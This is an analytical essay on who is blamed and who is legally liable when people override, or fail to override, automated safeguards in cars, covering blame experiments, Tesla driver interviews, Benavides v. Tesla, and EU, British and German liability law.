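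Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine could deliver radiation while indicating that it had not, so the technician gave the dose again. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. Elish infers that operators tend to become crumple zones soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it properly.

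In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to recognise her as a person. The car, a Volvo, had its own safety features, including automatic braking, but these were off while Uber's software drove. The automatic braking would probably have stopped the car in time. Soon afterwards, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the safety driver were possible. Video showed the driver looking down shortly before the crash.

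Elish defines a crumple zone as misplaced blame, but it is hard to tell how much blame is misplaced without knowing how much the person deserved. The operators at Three Mile Island did switch off the pumps, and the safety driver's job was to watch the road. Headlines show that reporters focused on the nearest person, but not how much they overstated that person's share of the blame.

### Whom people blame in experiments

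Experiments can vary who made the mistake while keeping everything else the same. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked Americans to judge imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The main driver controlled the car, while the second watched and could override. In some cars a person drove and software could override, as in Toyota's Guardian system, and in others the roles were reversed, as in Tesla's Autopilot.

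In one kind of crash, the main driver was on a safe course until the second driver wrongly took over and swerved into the pedestrian. In the other, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two scores. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the paper, list the averages from an experiment with 786 people:

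| What happened | Who made a mistake | Blame for the person | Blame for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car wrongly overrode the person | Car | 19 | 84 |
| The person wrongly overrode the car | Person | 87 | 16 |
| The car failed to override a mistaken person | Both | 78 | 53 |
| The person failed to override a mistaken car | Both | 73 | 57 |

When only one side made a mistake, participants blamed that side, whether it was a person or a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the person more, even if the car had the final say. In cars where software did both jobs, each program received a blame score of about 68 for the same mistakes, so sharing control with a person reduced the machine's blame by 11 to 15 points. The results suggest that a person acts as a crumple zone for the machine's blame only if the person also made a mistake, since participants hardly blamed a driver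 whom the car had wrongly overridden.

The size of the effect is less certain. In the first two experiments, people blamed the person about 17 points more than the car when both had erred. In a later one, 375 people read about the crashes in realistic newspaper articles, and the gap was 11 points. It fell to 2.6 points when the researchers repeated that version with a nationally representative sample of 2,000. Awad and Levine favour federal safety standards because they expect juries to go too easy on carmakers, but a gap of 2.6 points is weak support for that prediction.

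The experiments also leave two of the six cases untested, because none included a correct override. They all concerned cars. Awad and Levine conjecture that people might evaluate doctors and judges in the same way, but a doctor who rejects a computer's advice may have hours to think and can write down a reason, and both could change how people assign blame.

Blame of this kind could influence how safeguards work. Suppose a carmaker cares only about avoiding blame, and that nobody blames it when its software decides correctly. Using the table's figures, wrongly intervening costs the carmaker 84 points and wrongly holding back costs 53. If $q$ is the chance that the driver is making a fatal mistake, intervening costs less blame on average when

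$$53q > 84(1-q)$$

The software would then step in only when $q$ was above 61 percent. If either mistake kills one pedestrian, a 50 percent threshold would save the most lives, so the carmaker would allow some avoidable deaths. A person supervising the software who reasoned the same way would wait until they were 54 percent sure it was wrong (87 points against 73). Both would lean towards leaving the other alone, the carmaker more strongly.

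People also seem to give little weight to what a driver was able to do. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) had 250 licensed drivers read about Robyn, whose partly automated car has driven well for a long time. The car meets a situation it cannot handle and tells Robyn to take over at once. Robyn fails to, and the car crashes. Robyn was watching the road in one version, and in the others was using the entertainment system or daydreaming, for a shorter or longer time.

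Participants understood that distraction made Robyn less able to take over, but they did not hold Robyn less responsible. They rated Robyn about 65 points more responsible than the car and 56 points more responsible than the manufacturer, and it made little difference whether Robyn was daydreaming or reading the news. Beckers and colleagues call this a culpability gap, because participants held Robyn responsible beyond Robyn's ability to prevent the crash.

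Many participants gave reasons resembling the argument about the drunk driver, saying that Robyn had chosen to use such a car and had a duty to supervise it. This argument is fair when the driver reads the news for several minutes, weaker when the driver's mind wanders, and weakest when Robyn watched the road throughout and still could not take over in time. Yet participants held Robyn mainly responsible in that last case too. Four in five had rarely or never driven a partly automated car, so they may not have known how hard such a takeover is.

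### Drivers who accept the blame

People who use these systems know more about them, and some willingly accept the blame. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, analysed interviews with 99 users of Tesla's Autopilot and an early version of its Full Self-Driving software. They held that responsibility should trace to the driver, as Tesla's instructions do, and examined whether drivers knew the rules, stayed ready to act and accepted responsibility.

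The drivers generally knew the rules, and those who discussed responsibility accepted it. One said "I'm completely responsible for it" and expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot. Even so, several paid less attention with Autopilot on familiar highways, and some rested a hand on the wheel just heavily enough to prevent the car's warnings. They were more alert with Full Self-Driving, which they trusted less. Drivers were therefore less prepared to override the software when it seemed more reliable, though they were just as responsible.

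Suryana and colleagues also tested tracking, by asking whether four safety features behaved as Tesla described and as drivers expected. Emergency braking sometimes prevented a crash that the driver had not seen coming, but at other times the car braked for no reason. They cite a 2023 study in which 78 percent of drivers were unable to override such "phantom braking". A driver who cannot stop this braking in fast traffic is in the same position as one whose hard limit relies on an old map.

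Suryana and colleagues conclude that Tesla's systems do not fully meet either condition. The drivers they interviewed came mainly from online groups for Tesla owners and described their own habits, so the interviews show that drivers disengage but not how often. The conclusion about tracing also depends on applying that condition to the driver, since an engineer at Tesla could satisfy it instead.

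### Does an override button close the gap?

Beckers and colleagues cite several experiments in which people shifted responsibility to the car or its maker when the driver had no means of overriding it. Adding an override button is therefore likely to move blame back to the driver, whether or not the driver can use it in time. Suppose a driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the road and steer, but the car gives only two seconds' warning. The driver could not prevent the crash, but the public would probably still blame them because the car had a button. With ten seconds' warning, the driver could take over in time, and it would be fair to blame them for ignoring the warning.

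Blame is not the only kind of responsibility that can be missing. Santoni de Sio and colleagues distinguish gaps in culpability, when nobody deserves blame, from gaps in accountability, when nobody can explain to the people affected or to the public what a system did, and gaps in active responsibility, when people cannot carry out their duties. A usable button can close a gap in culpability, but it does not help anyone explain why the software failed unless the car also records what its sensors detected. The button may even weaken active responsibility at the manufacturer, if engineers come to rely on the driver to catch their mistakes.

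If a car has a speed limit that no one can override and an ill passenger dies on the way to hospital, there is no driver to blame. The officials who required the limit may not deserve blame either, if they considered such emergencies and were right that the limit would save more lives. They still owe the passenger's family an explanation of why they ruled out an override.

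## Who is legally liable after an override?

Legal liability need not follow moral blame, and the law can even excuse a careless manufacturer if its carelessness did not affect the outcome. When a driver overrides a car's safeguard and then crashes, a court may have to divide the damages between the driver and the company that decided what the override would do. A jury in Miami did this in August 2025.

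### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, which combined cruise control with automatic steering. Away from highways, the cruise control was limited to 45 mph, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph. A dashboard message warned that the cruise control would not brake, but the car kept steering. McGee dropped his phone and bent down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby.

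In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) let the main claims go to trial. According to the evidence it sets out, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor sounded an alarm. McGee accepted that if he had been watching the road, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at 62 mph.

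Tesla defended itself by saying that McGee had been "speeding and overriding the car's system", in a statement reported in Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025). *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial* reports that, after the trial, the company argued that it should not be liable for offering safety features just because a reckless driver overrode them, and that such liability would discourage companies from developing them.

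The plaintiffs' experts alleged three main design defects:

1. Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, and the car's satellite positioning could tell what kind of road it was on. General Motors' rival system, Super Cruise, already refused to work elsewhere.
2. Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. After repeated warnings it switched off for the rest of the trip, which Tesla called a strikeout, but a driver could restore it by pulling over and briefly putting the car in park. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, one of them on the fatal trip, and on average he had Autopilot back within two and a half minutes.
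3. The car detected obstacles but did not warn the driver or brake.

None of these concerned McGee's ability to exceed 45 mph. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that he could have accelerated just as easily without Autopilot, so the case does not show that a soft speed limit is defective. The problem was the partial override. Pressing the pedal removed the speed cap, but the car kept steering itself, and McGee testified that he had expected it to stop for a parked car.

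Tesla's better argument was about causation. One of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that nobody could know whether McGee would have reached for his phone without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in cars that didn't have it. Bloom answered that Florida law required the plaintiffs to show only that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash, and that a crash can have several such factors. The evidence for the second defect was the strongest because it came from McGee's own record. If a strikeout had disabled Autopilot for a week, as Tesla later arranged, he would probably have been steering. The evidence for the third was weaker because Tesla said its emergency brakes were not designed for a stationary car seen side-on, and the plaintiffs' experts knew of no other car that would have stopped.

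### The shares and the appeal

The jury put 33 percent of the fault on Tesla. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists awards against the company of $19.5 million to the Benavides estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. The jurors valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own share, so Tesla owes nothing towards the remaining $86 million or so, and McGee was not a defendant in the case.

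Bloom refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the company's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, especially since the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Bloom had written before the trial that a reasonable jury could find "reckless disregard of human life". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) objects to a legal duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, and lists the appeal as pending.

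Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The states want the limit based on Tesla's own share of the compensation, which would cap punitive damages at about $128 million and cut the total from $243 million to about $170 million. A limit based on the whole loss would be $387 million, well above what the jury awarded.

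### Foreseeable misuse

An override doesn't end a product liability claim, because courts consider how people will really use a product. Under Florida's consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Florida courts also use a risk-utility test, in which they consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. Under either test, a maker that can foresee carelessness may have to design for it.

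Tesla foresaw the misuse, and its cars also recorded it as it happened. A company that logs every override will find it hard to convince a court that it didn't expect them. This could tempt companies to log less, but a court may also ask why a company chose not to keep those records.

Foreseeability has limits as a basis for liability. Florida courts do not expect a product to be foolproof or to have the safest possible design, and nearly any machine can injure somebody who misuses it. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. In *Benavides*, the victims were bystanders who had neither chosen the car nor misused it.

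A claimant who argues that a safeguard was too easy to override has to show that the maker should have expected the override and could have made it harder or less dangerous. McGee never pressed the accelerator more than a fifth of the way down. The warning about braking appeared 66 seconds before the crash, and the car kept steering until it aborted Autopilot 1.65 seconds before impact. The car could have sounded a chime after ten seconds, or slowed down once his hands were off the wheel and his foot was off the accelerator, while still letting him accelerate.

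When nobody can override a safeguard, its maker must foresee legitimate needs instead of misuse. If a car will not go above 50 on a fast road, its driver can argue that a version with an override was a reasonable alternative. The maker can answer with evidence that overrides cause more deaths than they prevent, as Carsten's models of speed limiters suggest, though a jury that has just heard about one victim may not be persuaded by statistics. The maker has a stronger defence if a law required the hard limit. American courts sometimes bar state-law claims that conflict with a federal safety standard.

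Software complicates what may seem the easiest case, a safeguard that acts wrongly, such as a brake that stops the car for no reason. A manufacturing defect normally means that one item differs from the maker's design. Every copy of a program has the same fault, so the claimant usually has to explain what is wrong with the design itself. The new European rules help claimants most in cases of this kind.

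### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs older ones, so for some years two nearly identical cars may come under different rules. Under both directives, claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not that the maker was careless.

The new directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it is built into a machine or supplied separately, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A digital service counts as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. The preamble's example is traffic data for a navigation system, and a feed of speed limits for a speed limiter is much the same.

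Makers used to escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product left their hands. They now lose that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a connected service within their control, or from their failure to supply an update that safety requires. The maker of a car whose speed limiter uses an old map may therefore have to pay even when nobody is to blame for the delay in updating it. Claims generally expire ten years after a product goes on sale, but the EU requires speed assistance to stay accurate for 14 years. A crash in the twelfth year would fall outside the directive unless a substantial modification had restarted the ten-year period.

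A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take account of reasonably foreseeable use, and the preamble extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration by someone using a machine. McGee's conduct fits that description quite well, though a court might think that groping for a phone at 62 mph goes beyond a lapse. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. This would cover an emergency brake that detects a car but fails to activate.

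The law also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once they present a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the maker fails to comply, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The maker can rebut each of these presumptions.

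The biggest difference from Florida concerns shared fault. Under the directive, a third party's fault does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. If the *Benavides* jury had applied that rule, Tesla would have owed the whole $129 million and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. The directive provides no punitive damages, however, so the total would still have been lower than the verdict. (European courts also award much less than American juries for grief and pain.)

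### The directive that the EU dropped

The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, and allows claims mainly against manufacturers, importers and similar companies. It does not help a job applicant rejected because a recruiter failed to override a biased ranking. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for such fault-based claims, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

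The proposal would have left fault to national law but made it easier to connect the fault to the harm. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If an employer had not monitored its software as instructed, or had not suspended it when the AI Act required, a court could have presumed that this failure caused the harmful output. Individuals could then have relied on the AI Act's oversight duties, which are otherwise enforced mainly by regulators. Claimants would still have had to prove that the output caused a loss, for example that they would have got the job under a fairer ranking.

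### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Product liability does not change who counts as the driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, changes who counts as responsible for driving. In 2025, the government announced that it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

Before a car can drive itself under the Act, the government must authorise it, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. This company, called the authorised self-driving entity, will usually be the carmaker or the software developer. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or make amends, or suspend the authorisation.

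The person who could take the controls is the "user-in-charge". While the system drives, that person has immunity from offences that arise from how the car is driven, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The immunity doesn't cover insurance, the condition of the car or whether children are wearing seat belts. The user must also stay fit to drive, which includes staying sober.

A handover begins with a "transition demand", a request that the user take control within a set period. The user keeps the immunity during that period unless they take over sooner. After it ends, they are legally responsible as an ordinary driver would be, even if they have not touched the wheel. The Act therefore requires enough notice for the user to get ready, and a car that can cope safely if nobody responds. This is fairer than the treatment of Robyn, the fictional driver whom people blamed for missing a takeover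 that came without warning. How fair it is in practice will depend on the length of the period. A UN rule on automated lane keeping normally gives drivers at least ten seconds before the car begins to stop itself.

Criminal immunity would not settle who compensates an injured pedestrian. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim against the maker. If a person was driving, the same insurer normally pays under the ordinary policy, so the victim doesn't have to find out who was in control before being paid. The insurer can refuse some claims by policyholders who altered the software or neglected a safety-critical update, and it owes nothing to a user whose negligence in switching the system on was the only cause of the accident.

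McGee would have had no immunity under the 2024 Act, because Autopilot requires a driver to watch the road and could not have qualified as self-driving. The Act would instead have affected Tesla's advertising, since it criminalises marketing that could confuse people about whether a car can drive itself. American regulators had concluded that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control.

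### Germany

German law reaches a similar result for victims by a different route. The keeper of a car, usually its owner, is strictly liable for injuries it causes, and compulsory insurance pays. The driver is also liable unless they prove they were not at fault. Both rules still apply when software drives, but the cap on the keeper's strict liability for death and injury rises from €5 million to €10 million per accident.

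Since 2017, German drivers have been allowed to turn their attention from the road while an approved automated system is driving. They must take over without delay when the system prompts them to, or when the need should be obvious from the circumstances. A driver has a duty to override even without a warning if, for example, the car plainly fails to detect a police officer directing traffic. The British rule is clearer, because the user-in-charge's duty generally starts with the car's request.

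### Who commanded what?

All these rules depend on knowing what the person did and what the machine did. Three kinds of record can help.

| Record | What it covers | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, pedals and some safety systems for about five seconds before a crash | In the US, mainly the owner, or others with consent or a court order; in the EU, authorities for accident research |
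| Recorder for automated driving, under the UN lane-keeping rule | When the system went on or off, asked for a takeover, or suppressed the driver's input | Whoever national law allows |
| Maker's own logs | Warnings, steering, detected objects and sometimes video | The maker, unless a court orders disclosure |

An event data recorder would have missed most of what mattered in *Benavides*. It would have shown a foot on the accelerator and no braking, which fits Tesla's account. The warning that the cruise control would not brake came more than a minute before the crash, well before the five seconds a recorder covers. The recorder would also have missed the 23 strikeouts, which were in the car's logs.

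Tesla also told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist. An independent researcher later recovered the data, and Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Few claimants could afford to check a company's claims about its own records. The EU's presumption against makers who withhold evidence would help only if the court learns that the evidence exists.

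Even complete logs can leave the effect of an override in dispute. Both sides in *Benavides* agreed on how far McGee pressed the accelerator, but disagreed about whether this had disabled the emergency braking. One of the plaintiffs' experts could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the brakes or the brakes had failed by themselves. A useful log would therefore record each command and its effect, for example "driver pressed accelerator; speed cap lifted; automatic braking off; steering on".

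Even then, the log would not show why the driver acted. National Transportation Safety Board investigators found that a Tesla driver in a fatal Texas crash "overrode" Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A pedal reading is the same whether a driver wanted to speed up or mistook the accelerator for the brake.

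German law deals with access to driving data more directly. A car with an approved automated system must store the time and place of each change of control, takeover request and technical fault. The car's keeper must ensure that anyone who needs the data for an accident claim receives them. The data are kept for six months, or for three years after a crash, but they show only whether the human or the system was supposed to be driving.

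### The speeding driver

The table shows how three legal systems would treat the two drivers on the 50 km/h road. It assumes that a person is driving an ordinary car with a speed limiter.

| Case | Florida | EU directive | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient driver pushes through a soft limit and hits a pedestrian | The driver pays for their share, and the maker for its own if the design was defective | National law makes the driver's side pay; a maker whose defect contributed owes the full loss | The driver's insurer pays; the maker is liable if the product was defective |
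| Hospital driver does the same | As above, but the emergency may reduce the driver's fault | As above; the emergency matters more to the offence than to the compensation | The insurer pays if the driver was negligent, taking account of the emergency |
| A hard limit holds the impatient driver to 50 | No harm, so no claim | No harm, so no claim | No harm, so no claim |
| A hard limit delays the hospital driver and the passenger dies | The family must prove a defect and that the delay probably caused the death | A defect may be easier to prove, but the delay must still matter | Similar to Florida, without a jury |

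Suppose the impatient driver causes €1 million of harm to a pedestrian, and a court attributes a fifth of the fault to a badly designed override. Under Florida's rule, the maker pays €200,000, and the pedestrian must collect the rest from a driver who may have little insurance. Under the EU directive, the maker owes the whole €1 million and bears the risk that the driver cannot reimburse it. Both systems are harsher on an injured driver. Since 2023, Florida has barred claims by people more than half at fault for their own injuries, and under the directive a court can reduce or reject a claim because of the victim's own fault.

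European makers can't be liable merely because drivers can override their limiters, since EU rules require limiters to allow this and the directive excuses defects that result from obeying the law. That excuse doesn't cover choices the law leaves to the maker, such as using a light and a few seconds of sound instead of a stronger permitted system. Even then, a claimant would have trouble arguing that an approved system was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

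A hard limiter could shift liability to the maker. It would break the same EU rules, and a court might presume that it was defective if the override requirement exists to prevent the harm that occurred. That seems likely for a driver stuck at 30 in front of a lorry on a fast road. It is less likely for the passenger on the way to hospital, whose family would also have to prove that the delay caused the death. The limiter added less than two minutes over five kilometres, and few doctors could testify that those minutes probably made the difference. If a future law required hard limiters, the maker would have a defence in the EU and probably in the United States. The family would then have to sue the state, which is usually harder.

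In a British car authorised to drive itself, a passenger who asks for 70 mph and is refused is not liable, and the company is responsible for the car's choice of 50 mph. If the passenger takes the controls and accelerates, they become the driver and lose that immunity. Someone rushing a patient to hospital can also take over and plead necessity in court afterwards. In an authorised car that the person inside could not take over, they would not have that option, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 would make the company operating the car answerable to the regulator for its driving. The company would not be liable to the patient's family for keeping to a lawful speed unless they could prove a defect or negligence.
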